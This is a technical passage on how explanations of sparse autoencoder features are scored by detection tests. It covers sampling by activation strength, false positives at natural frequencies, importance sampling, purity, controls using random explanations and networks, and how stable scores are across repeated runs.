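In the invented feature with exponentially distributed strengths, the strongest tenth of contexts accounts for 33% of the total activation and the weakest half for only 15%, so giving every tenth the same weight arguably overstates the importance of the weak half. But the usual top-activation sample is much smaller than a tenth of the contexts. The 20 strongest of 1,000 contexts account for about 10% of the total activation, so even if contexts are weighted by activation, a test on those 20 leaves out about 90% of the total.

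A more consistent approach is to weight each positive by its activation. SAEBench in effect does this for two of its four positives. For the invented explanation "stop after don't", whose sensitivity falls from 0.95 in the strongest tenth to 0.40 in the weakest, the choice of weights gives:

| Weighting of the positives | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Strongest tenth only | 0.95 |
| By activation, with exponentially distributed strengths | 0.83 |
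| Equal for all activating contexts | 0.68 |

Activation weighting is better for a researcher who wants to know what the feature adds to the model's computation, while equal weighting is better for someone who sees that a feature is active in a text and looks up its explanation. Most of the activations that person sees will be weak, and equal weighting counts them as much as strong ones.

Another defence is that weak activations are partly noise, which EleutherAI thought especially likely in SAEs with smaller dictionaries. There is some support for the milder claim that weak activations are less specific to the concept, though not random. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that responds mainly to apostrophes, particularly at high activations, and found that it activated more weakly on conceptually similar tokens, such as other punctuation.

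The buffer and food features are evidence against treating all weak activations as noise, because for each feature one of the explanations predicted most of its weak activations. Lower sensitivity in the bottom tenths could, by itself, mean either that the activations there have no pattern or that the explainer failed to find one.

A tester could separate the two by having the explainer write a second explanation from weak contexts only, then testing it on other weak contexts. A score well above chance would show that there is something to explain. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method used on image models, Clustered Compositional Explanations, which divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and explains each separately.

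If weak activations turn out to be noise, the tester can set a minimum strength and sample evenly above it. Activating contexts below this threshold should be left out of the test, because counting them as negatives would penalise an explanation for covering texts that do activate the feature. The tester should also report how many activating contexts the threshold removes, since a high enough threshold reduces the test to top-activation sampling.

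As with hard negatives, a tester can oversample strong activations and correct for it afterwards. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al., CVPR) introduces such a correction for image models, to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept in an image. The method samples more images that activate the neuron strongly and in which a model that takes little compute also detects the concept, then gives these overrepresented images less weight in the calculation. It needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

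For detection, the same correction is a weighted average. If half of the positives come from the top tenth of activating contexts and half from the rest, the overall sensitivity is 0.1 times the sensitivity on the top tenth plus 0.9 times the sensitivity on the rest. Oversampling strong contexts in this way helps little when every activating context counts equally, because strong contexts are then no more informative than weak ones. It makes more sense for correlation or activation-weighted sensitivity, where a few strong contexts determine much of the result.

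With decile sampling, the tester can also report sensitivity for each tenth from the same results, so readers can apply their own weights. These numbers are rough for a single feature. With ten contexts per tenth, a true sensitivity of 0.5 will often come out as 0.3 or 0.7. The decline that Paulo and colleagues found is an average over hundreds of features. To establish it for one feature, a tester would need closer to 100 contexts from each tenth, which would cost several cents per feature at their 2024 prices for Llama 70B.

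## Tests at the frequencies of ordinary text

A detection test usually has about as many positives as negatives. In ordinary text, negatives outnumber the positives of a typical SAE feature by thousands to one, so an error rate that looks small in the test can produce far more false positives than correct detections. This matters both for searching a corpus for one feature and for identifying which of an SAE's features are active in one text. The odds are the same on average in both cases, because if 50 of 131,000 features are active at each token, the average feature is active at 50 of every 131,000 tokens.

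### Replacing the encoder with explanations

An SAE's encoder uses the model's internal activations to compute which features are active and how strongly. EleutherAI tested whether a language model could predict these values from only the text and the explanations. If it could, researchers could feed the predicted activations back into the original model and get nearly the same output.

The SAE came from layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B and had 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at any given token. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, read a 32-token sequence and judged from a feature's explanation whether the feature was active at the last token. For each of more than 1,000 sequences, it judged all the active features and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. EleutherAI also tried several variations:

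| Set-up | Sensitivity | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations written from the whole activation range | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Explanations written from the strongest contexts | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Scorer fine-tuned for the task | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Scorer also told each explanation's detection score | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The scorer missed more than half of the active features in the basic set-up, and using a much larger scorer hardly helped. Fine-tuning made it better at rejecting inactive features but worse at recognising active ones. Giving it each explanation's detection score, as a guide to how reliable the explanation was, raised sensitivity the most.

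At an AUROC of 0.82, a randomly chosen inactive feature ranks above a randomly chosen active one 18% of the time. With 131,000 features, an active feature has on average about 23,600 inactive ones ranked above it.

### From 90% specificity to 13,000 false positives

The scorer correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive features. Applied to the whole dictionary, the remaining 10% comes to about 13,000 features wrongly labelled as active, compared with 21 correctly identified ones (42% of 50). The next table keeps sensitivity at 0.42 and changes only specificity:

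| Specificity | False positives per token | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,095 | 0.2% | 66.0% |
| 99% | 1,310 | 1.6% | 70.5% |
| 99.9% | 131 | 14% | 71.0% |
| 99.99% | 13 | 62% | 71.0% |

Each false positive adds its decoder direction to the rebuilt activation vector, so thousands of them would outweigh the features that belong there. EleutherAI therefore puts the requirement at 99.9% to 99.99%. Even at 99.9%, false positives outnumber the 50 truly active features. Balanced accuracy barely changes over the last three rows, while precision rises almost fortyfold.

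Even the F1 of 0.24 is inflated, because the test included only 1,000 inactive features. With all 131,000 features and the same error rates, F1 would be about 0.003, while the AUROC would stay at 0.82.

A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. When EleutherAI accepted only about 50 features, the number usually active, the selection contained no active feature most of the time. The scorer was overconfident, and even a cutoff of 99.9% confidence left about 170 features.

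The usual detection test is too small to show whether an explanation meets this requirement. A perfect result on 100 random negatives is compatible with a specificity of 97%, which would mean about 3,900 false positives per token. Showing with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 negatives with no mistakes.

Scorer errors probably cause some of the false positives. Suppose an explanation is exactly right and its feature is active in 0.1% of contexts, but the scorer wrongly marks 1% of the other contexts as active. Precision is then about 9%, even if the scorer catches every positive. Low precision on ordinary text is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it first appears.

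### Strong activations and the value of detection scores

Missing half of the active features matters less if the missed ones are weak. EleutherAI tested this separately on 100 sequences of 64 tokens. It rebuilt the layer's activations from only some of the truly active features and compared the model's next-token predictions with the original ones. With the strongest 20% of active features, the difference was of the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. Randomly chosen features gave a similar result only when they included most of the active ones.

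The scorer was also better at recognising strongly active features, so a sensitivity below 50% can be enough for what EleutherAI calls "coherent" text. But this result is for an easier task, in which the scorer only had to identify active features, EleutherAI supplied their true activation values, and false positives didn't count. Even then, missing a few of the strongest features could ruin the model's predictions. When the scorer had to predict the activation strength of active features on a scale from 0 to 9, the correlation with the true values was only 0.16, or 0.21 with explanations written from the strongest contexts.

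In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) carried out the full replacement on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. They used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates one of the model's processing steps instead of rebuilding its activations. It had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. Specificity was about 80%, which would mean around 6,500 false positives. They reduced these by rescaling each feature's predictions to match how often and how strongly the feature is normally active. This set most false positives to zero, along with many correct predictions.

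After the rescaling, the model performed about as badly as when Paulo and Belrose replaced the transcoder's output with zeros. Predictions based on the explanations were therefore hardly better than predicting that every feature is inactive.

Features with higher detection scores still had higher sensitivity and specificity in both experiments. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the features, choosing those with the highest detection scores did less damage than choosing at random. They point out that the agreement is not very surprising, because detection is a similar task. Both also use randomly chosen negatives, so the result doesn't show that a high score rules out confusion between similar features. EleutherAI found that the relationship flattens at both ends of the scale. A detection score can help a researcher choose the better explanations in a dictionary, but it doesn't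 show that any of them is precise enough to replace the encoder.

### Why testers cannot simply use a random sample

Scoring a random sample is the most direct way to measure precision on ordinary text, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* explains why this fails for rare features. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample may well contain neither. If so, an explanation that mentions only Socrates gets perfect accuracy because the scorer correctly answers "does not fire" every time, and so does any other explanation that matches nothing in the sample.

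If each activation falls in a different 32-token context, the feature is active in 0.32% of contexts. A random sample of 100 contexts then has a 73% chance of containing no positives. In that case, sensitivity and balanced accuracy are undefined, because both require dividing by the number of positives, which is zero. Accuracy is defined but nearly useless, even in a large sample, because predicting that the feature never fires is right for 99.7% of contexts. If a feature is active almost everywhere, a random sample may instead contain no negatives that could reveal false positives.

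A larger sample would work but would be expensive. To get 100 positives for this feature, a tester would need about 31,000 random contexts. At Paulo and colleagues' 2024 prices for Llama 70B, testing on that many contexts would cost about $1.80 per feature, or roughly $240,000 for a dictionary of 131,000 features if all of them were this rare. The usual test with 200 contexts costs about one cent per feature.

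Some researchers leave out features that activate too rarely in their corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports drawing 2,000 random features from an SAE for the model Apertus-8B to obtain 250 that exceeded a minimum activation somewhere in the evaluation texts. For Pythia-160M, drawing 300 was enough. The average score then covers only the more frequent features, as it does with the minimum of 200 examples in Delphi's example settings.

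### Importance sampling

A cheaper way is to oversample informative contexts and correct for it afterwards, as in the "stop" example with 50 hard negatives. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the general estimator, which for M test contexts x₁ to x_M reads:

estimate = (1/M) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

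Here p is the probability of a context in ordinary text, q is the probability that the tester picks it, and f is the quantity to average. If f is 1 when the scorer labels a context as activating and 0 when it doesn't, the weighted average estimates how often the scorer would label ordinary contexts as activating. A context that the tester picks ten times as often as it occurs in ordinary text gets a weight of one tenth.

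Take an invented feature that is active in 0.1% of contexts. Another 0.9% of contexts do not activate it but resemble those that do, and the remaining 99% are unrelated. The tester scores 100 contexts of each kind, so each group makes up a third of the test:

| Group | Share of ordinary text | Weight (p/q) | Contexts accepted | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.1% | 0.003 | 70 | 0.21 |
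| Inactive but similar | 0.9% | 0.027 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated | 99% | 2.97 | 1 | 2.97 |
| All | 100% | | 101 | 3.99 |

In the raw test, 70 of the 101 accepted contexts are positives, so the precision is 69%. After weighting, the estimated precision is 0.21/3.99, or 5%. The scorer would accept an estimated 1.3% of ordinary contexts (3.99/300).

The estimate in this example depends heavily on a single unrelated context, which accounts for three quarters of the weighted total. If the scorer had rejected that context, the estimated precision would have been 21%. If it had accepted one more unrelated context, the estimate would have been 3%. The formula is correct on average for any suitable choice of q, but its random error can be larger than that of a plain random sample. The error is small when the weighted contributions are similar in size. In this example, the tester should score many more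 unrelated contexts, perhaps 2,000 instead of 100, while 100 positives may well be enough.

Weighting can correct a test's score only if the test includes some contexts from every group. A test that takes positives only from the strongest activations and negatives only from similar features provides no information about weak activations or unrelated text.

### The crowd study on image models

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced a correction for image models that uses a form of importance sampling. They needed it because human raters provided the labels. Labeling all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600, and most labels would be uninformative because the concept is usually rare.

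In theory, the best plan is to pick each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation, but this depends on whether the concept is present, which the raters are supposed to find out. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches images with text, to guess where the concept appears. They combined this guided sampling with a 20% share of uniform sampling, so every image was at least a fifth as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling alone, and no weight could exceed 5. The unrelated contexts in the example above had a weight of about 3, but without such a limit, a badly chosen sample could have weights in the thousands.

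Guided sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13 (an earlier version of the study reported about 30). A second method, which combines several raters' answers and allows for their mistakes, reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they lowered the cost of a study with 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160, a 40-fold saving.

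How much the sampling helped depended on the guide. In a supplementary experiment with 180 images per neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues grouped neurons by how well SigLIP detected their concepts:

| SigLIP's AUROC for the concept | Average error, uniform sampling | Average error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.408 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
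| 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.513 | 0.210 |
| Above 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.089 |

A poor guide did no harm but saved almost nothing. For SAE explanations, a word search or a small embedding model could serve as the guide. Either would probably work much better for an explanation like "names of months" than for one like "text with a sarcastic tone".

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling by activation alone, which needs no guide. It was clearly better than uniform sampling but worse than guided sampling. It would be easy to use for SAE features because their activations are already cached. But it mainly helps find contexts that an explanation misses. A broad explanation's false positives are contexts where the feature is inactive, so finding them requires a guide based on the explanation.

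### Purity in the FADE framework

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) evaluates explanations with four scores, two of which use natural sentences. A language model rates how clearly each sentence expresses the described concept, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly), and the procedure discards sentences rated 1 as ambiguous. FADE then tests whether the feature's activation predicts the concept, the reverse of detection, which tests whether the explanation predicts the activation.

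Responsiveness is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so it measures how well activation separates sentences with the concept from those without it. Purity is the average precision of the same ranking. Starting with the most strongly activating sentence and moving down, r_j is the share of concept sentences found so far and p_j is the share of sentences so far that contain the concept:

average precision = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j

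Suppose five sentences, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, are rated 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0. Precision at the three concept sentences is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. Purity falls when a feature activates strongly on texts that its explanation doesn't cover, as the Socrates feature would on Los Angeles. *Semantic Regexes* also uses purity and describes it as a measure of retrieval.

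In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend average precision, among other metrics, because it passed their tests for missing and extra labels. Purity doesn't fully share this advantage, because Puri and colleagues compute it on natural sentences but not at natural frequencies. For each feature, they rate 50 sentences with the strongest activations and 450 spread over four bands of activation strength. They don't describe reweighting these sentences to match natural frequencies.

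In one of their examples, a feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", and purity is high even though the explanation, "belt", is too broad. Suppose that 540 of the 5.4 million sentences in the evaluation data mention a belt and that 54 of these contain the expression. The 50 sentences that activate the feature most strongly would all match "belt", and the other 450 test sentences would probably include no ordinary belts, so purity would be close to 1. Over all 5.4 million sentences, average precision would be about 0.1, because the feature ranks only a tenth of the belt sentences above unrelated text. Reweighting couldn't correct this unless the sample included sentences about ordinary belts.

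FADE detected this mistake with a third score, clarity, which uses texts that a language model writes from the explanation. Purity is more useful for finding strong activations that an explanation leaves out. Puri and colleagues used the three scores to check neuron explanations for Llama 3.1 8B that another group had selected and trained with simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, but worse purity.

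They also compared two SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,000 features and one with 65,000. Average purity fell from 0.60 for the smaller SAE to 0.56 for the larger with Neuronpedia's explanations, and from 0.69 to 0.66 with their own. The differences are small and come from a single layer, but they go in the opposite direction from the detection scores of Paulo and colleagues, which rose with dictionary size. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts so finely that the explainer has trouble describing the exact concept.

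## Controls with random explanations and networks, and repeat runs

A control puts something meaningless through the same test as the real thing. If the control scores about as well, the score does not measure what researchers think it measures. In detection scoring, a researcher can randomise the explanation, the SAE or the language model under study, and each choice tests a different claim. Repeat runs test whether a feature gets a similar score when it is scored again.

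### Random explanations and untrained SAEs

Paulo and colleagues got a median detection score of 0.51 for random explanations, compared with 0.74 for real explanations of a trained SAE. Random explanations should score near 0.5, because a scorer with an irrelevant explanation accepts the same share a of positives and negatives. Its sensitivity is then a and its specificity is 1 − a, so their average is 0.5.

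If random explanations score near chance, the scorer needs a relevant explanation and cannot recognise the positives by, say, their style alone. But this control only catches clues that the scorer uses. In the fuzzing runs that Chen examined, the number of marked tokens revealed the correct answers, but the language models didn't use it, so random explanations would probably have scored near chance there too.

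The control also can't show whether the negatives were hard enough, because a random explanation scores about 50% whether they are easy or hard. The explanation "the word stop" scores 99.8% on random negatives, which looks excellent next to 50% even though the explanation is far too broad.

A stricter control would give each feature the explanation of a similar feature. If the score barely changes, the explanation fits both features about equally well. The 101 features that share the explanation "plural nouns" would fail this control, since swapping identical explanations changes nothing.

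An SAE with random, untrained weights had a median score of 0.54, little better than random explanations. This is reassuring because people easily find patterns in the top examples of random features, as the annotators did in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. A pattern in ten strong examples may not predict activation in other contexts, and a detection test with positives from all ten strength levels checks whether it does.

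### SAEs trained on untrained networks

The next control still trains the SAE, but on a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of many sizes. They randomised the weights in several ways, such as drawing each one independently from a Gaussian distribution. In many settings, both the explanations' scores and the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations were about as good as for trained models.

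A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still responds differently to different words. Each token enters as its own vector, and the random layers don't necessarily erase the differences between these vectors. An SAE trained on the network's activations could therefore find a feature that activates on "stop" wherever it occurs. The explanation "the word stop" would then be correct and its high score justified, but the score would not be evidence that the language model had learned something.

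This account is an inference, but it suggests that easy negatives could hide a real difference between the networks. Suppose that a feature of the trained network activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and that the explainer writes "the word stop" for both networks:

| Feature | Score on random negatives | Score if the negatives contain "stop" wherever possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network: every "stop" | 100% | 100% (no such negatives exist) |
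| Trained network: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 99.8% | 50% |

Harder negatives would give the two networks different scores, but the untrained one would score higher because its feature is easier to describe. The score would then be a better measure of explanations, but it still wouldn't measure what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks, along with measures of how abstract a feature is. Such a measure could distinguish a feature that responds to one word from one that responds to an idea expressed in many different words.

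### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
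- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. For the interpretability test, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 features at random from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini explained each feature from up to 15 of its strongest contexts, then judged 50 activating contexts of varying strength and 50 random negatives against that explanation. With one common type of SAE, mean accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. About 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7.

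Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems.

The encoder determines which contexts activate a feature, and in the soft-frozen version training can change the encoder freely. The detection test does not use the decoder directions, which affect the score only by influencing how the encoder learns.

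The other is that a cosine limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. Let u be the random starting direction and y some meaningful direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector 0.8u + 0.6y also has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with y is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 may already be quite useful. They also tried limits of 0.9 and 0.95, which would reduce the largest possible cosine with y to 0.44 and 0.31. They report reconstruction, probing and editing results for these stricter limits, but no explanation scores.

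The frozen encoder is a better control for detection because it fixes the directions that determine when each feature activates. Its result is worse than the full SAE's but far above chance. A scorer that guessed on 100 contexts would get more than 70 right less than once in 10,000 tests. Some random directions therefore pick out text that a short explanation can describe. This is compatible with the median of 0.54 for untrained SAEs, since a sizeable minority of scores can be high even when the median is low.

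| Control | Random part | What training can still shape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanations, Paulo and colleagues | Explanation | Language model and SAE | Median of 0.51 |
| Untrained SAE, Paulo and colleagues | Whole SAE | Language model | Median of 0.54 |
| Frozen encoder, Korznikov and colleagues | Encoder directions | Language model, thresholds and decoder | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
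| Soft-frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues | Most of each decoder direction | Language model, encoder and part of the decoder | Mean of 0.88, against 0.90 |
| Untrained network, Heap and colleagues | Language model | SAE | Similar to trained models in many settings |

The first two controls look reassuring because they remove either the link between explanation and feature or everything the SAE has learned. In the later controls, training has partly or fully fitted the SAE to its network, and its features can follow regularities in the text. The high scores in these later controls show that an explanation can be correct even when nobody would call the feature a discovery about the model, not that the explanations are wrong.

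### Could easy test examples account for the high scores?

Top-activation sampling probably doesn't explain the small gap in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, because its positive examples varied in activation strength. Random negatives are a more plausible cause. The study's explanations for features of the restricted SAEs include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Random text contains few passages that nearly fit descriptions like these. If the fully trained SAEs have more specific features or more precise explanations than the restricted ones, testing against random negatives would hardly show the difference.

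This too is an inference, and one result from another study is evidence against it. When Delisle and Tan switched to hard negatives, the gap between GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B disappeared instead of growing. Settling the question would require scoring the trained and restricted SAEs on both kinds of negatives.

Decoder neighbours would be a poor source of negatives for that experiment. If a decoder's 73,728 directions are random and spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, even a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of only about 0.09. Texts that activate that neighbour would be little harder as negatives than random texts, so the test would be easier for the frozen SAE than for the trained one. Choosing negatives by text similarity, or by how much the features' activating contexts overlap, would be fairer.

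### Explanations with missing or extra labels

A random explanation is completely wrong, whereas most faulty explanations are partly right. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated such faults with two tests. In the missing labels test, they randomly deleted half of the labels of a unit's matching concept. In the extra labels test, they doubled the labels by giving each unlabelled input a label with probability L/(n − L), where L is the number of labelled inputs and n is the total number of inputs.

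A metric should give the altered labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001, and required more than 90% in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, average precision, and intersection over union, which always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. The table gives the results on real units for some of the metrics:

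| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

The two correlation rows differ only in how the examples were sampled. When a feature is rare and both the activations and the labels are yes-or-no, the correlation is approximately the square root of precision times sensitivity. Doubling the number of positive labels from a perfect explanation halves its precision, so the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the feature is.

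In the top-and-random version, extra labels can only appear among the 25 random inputs, and if none of these has one, the score stays the same. The chance of including at least one is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵, where γ is the share of inputs that activate the unit. This simple formula almost exactly reproduces what Oikarinen and colleagues found for simulated units:

| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Chance that 25 random inputs include an extra label | Simulated runs in which the correlation fell |
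|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Correlation therefore fails because of the choice of test inputs, not because of the metric itself. F1 passes because Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a sample that contained the extra labels. It would fail on the 50 inputs of the top-and-random test for the same reason as correlation. Even with 100 random negatives, a detection test has only about a 10% chance of including an extra label for a feature that is active in 0.1% of contexts.

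Real explanations that are too broad cover related extra inputs, not random ones, as "animals" does for a unit that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of breadth in an image classifier by replacing each concept with the next larger category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. F1 again fell for nearly every unit. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of units, compared with none when the extra labels were random. The random test may therefore understate how well balanced accuracy detects overly broad explanations, perhaps because many WordNet categories are more than twice as large as the original concept.

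A separate experiment used units whose function was known, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, close to F1 at 0.81, probably because most of the incorrect explanations named an unrelated concept and were easy to reject using balanced accuracy.

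### Repeating the whole procedure

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines how much scores change when researchers repeat the procedure with one choice altered. Apart from a comparison of three types of SAE for each model, the study uses one SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment as the target. It varies the following:

- the corpus: the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code
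- the draw of activating contexts, with five draws of 10 from the 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

The detection score is the AUROC for 10 top-activating contexts and 10 random negatives, so the test combines easy positives with easy negatives.

The main measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

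ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects score differences that persist across runs, while the variance within features reflects how much a single feature's score changes from run to run. The ICC would be 1 if every feature kept exactly the same score, and 0.5 if the two variances were equal. The study adopts a convention that treats values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

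The next table gives the ICC for detection and how many of the ten highest-scoring features in one run were also in the top ten of another. The second figure is calculated from the overlap relative to chance that the study reports. Chance alone would give about 0.5 features.

| What changed | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B | Shared top-ten features, Pythia-160M | Shared top-ten features, Apertus-8B |
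|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of contexts | 0.18 | 0.07 | about 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | about 2 | about 4 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 | 3 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | about 9 | about 9 |

Scores are fairly stable when only the explanation changes, but they lose most of that stability when the contexts change. In this test, a feature's score depended more on which contexts the tester happened to pick than on which of two models wrote the explanation. The high values in the last two rows call for some caution, because a feature that happens to get easy contexts keeps that advantage in every run that reuses them, and the ICC counts the advantage as a lasting difference between features.

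Low values are partly legitimate when the corpus changes, because a feature may behave differently in code than in encyclopedia articles. But the study also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The five draws came from a single corpus, so differences between corpora can't explain their low values.

### How much of the instability comes from the small test

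With 10 positives, 10 negatives and yes-or-no answers, changing one answer moves the AUROC by 0.05. In a typical draw for Pythia-160M, the scores had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.055. With an ICC of 0.18, this implies that lasting differences between features had a standard deviation of about 0.02, while a single feature's score moved by about 0.05 from draw to draw, the equivalent of one changed answer.

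The ICC is low because the test is noisy and the features hardly differ in their scores. A mean of 0.62 is surprisingly low for such easy contexts, possibly because the detection prompt has no solved examples, unlike the prompt that Paulo and colleagues used.

A larger test should be much more stable. In Paulo and colleagues' test with 200 contexts, the middle half of features scored between 0.63 and 0.85, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. Chance variation from the choice of contexts would be about 0.03. If this were the only source of instability, the ICC would be around 0.96. The real value would be lower because a new draw also changes the explanation, but the values of 0.18 and 0.07 don't apply to every detection test.

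Averaging several runs also makes scores more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k runs as k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). To reach a reliability of 0.75, a tester would need about 14 runs for Pythia-160M (280 contexts per feature) and about 40 for Apertus-8B (800 contexts per feature).

### Stable averages, unstable rankings

This instability doesn't show in the averages. Over the five draws, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 for Pythia-160M and between 0.599 and 0.604 for Apertus-8B, because gains for some features cancelled out losses for others. The test would look almost perfectly repeatable to a researcher who reported only the mean, even though picking the ten best features for closer study would produce a nearly new list with every draw. Ties probably add to the instability, because many features must share the same score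 when scores move in steps of 0.05.

The score can also stay the same when the explanation changes. For one Apertus-8B feature, the explainer described titles and headings from Pile text, passive constructions from Wikipedia text, and comments in assembly code from GitHub text. The detection score was 0.60 each time. This resembles the neurons in BERT that seemed to represent something different in every dataset. The feature's explanations still had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 under a text embedding model, so checking explanations for similarity is not a reliable way to notice the problem.

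The study mainly concludes that choices in the procedure account for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does. In its detection results on Pythia-160M, the corpus accounts for 60% of the variation and the type of SAE for 1%. On Apertus-8B, the detailed results give 46% and 15%, while the main text gives 50% and 11%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because researchers can follow one feature across corpora, but a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so only the averages show the effect of SAE type.

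Those averages are not always close. On Apertus-8B, one type of SAE had a mean detection score of 0.70 and the other two had 0.62, a gap far larger than the differences between draws. But the first SAE's average on the Pile ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 across experiments, probably because some experiments included features with fewer than ten activating contexts. If a feature has only one such context and it appears in both the explainer's prompt and the test, the scorer is very likely to identify it. Requiring ten contexts would have removed about half of the Apertus-8B features. An apparent difference between SAEs can therefore come from the rule for which features to include.

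### A reporting checklist

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reviews earlier findings on what affects these scores, such as the choice of examples and the size of the explainer, but does not count how many papers report each choice. To make results easier to compare, it proposes that every paper should state:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
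- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

It also proposes a stability check, in which researchers repeat the procedure with new draws and treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would give. Detection's ICC is below 0.5 on both models. On Pythia-160M, its overlap is barely above the threshold, at 2.09 times chance, with a confidence interval that extends to zero.

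The checklist has no entry for the negatives, although switching from random to hard negatives can lower a score far more than a new draw does. It also leaves out the scorer, which the study kept fixed. Both omissions matter because a repeatable test can still miss the same mistake every time. "The word stop" would get nearly the same high score in each run with new random negatives, and a paper could complete the checklist without revealing why.

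## Comparison with human judgment

Researchers have compared detection scores with human judgment by having people rate explanations, do the scorer's task themselves, or write their own explanations. How well the scores match human judgment depends a good deal on the task.

### Ratings of 81 explanations

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a total of 700 contexts, with at least five contexts per explanation. For each context, the rater chose one of four options:

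1. The explanation is not related to the text.
2. It is vaguely related.
3. It is incomplete, but what it describes is present in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

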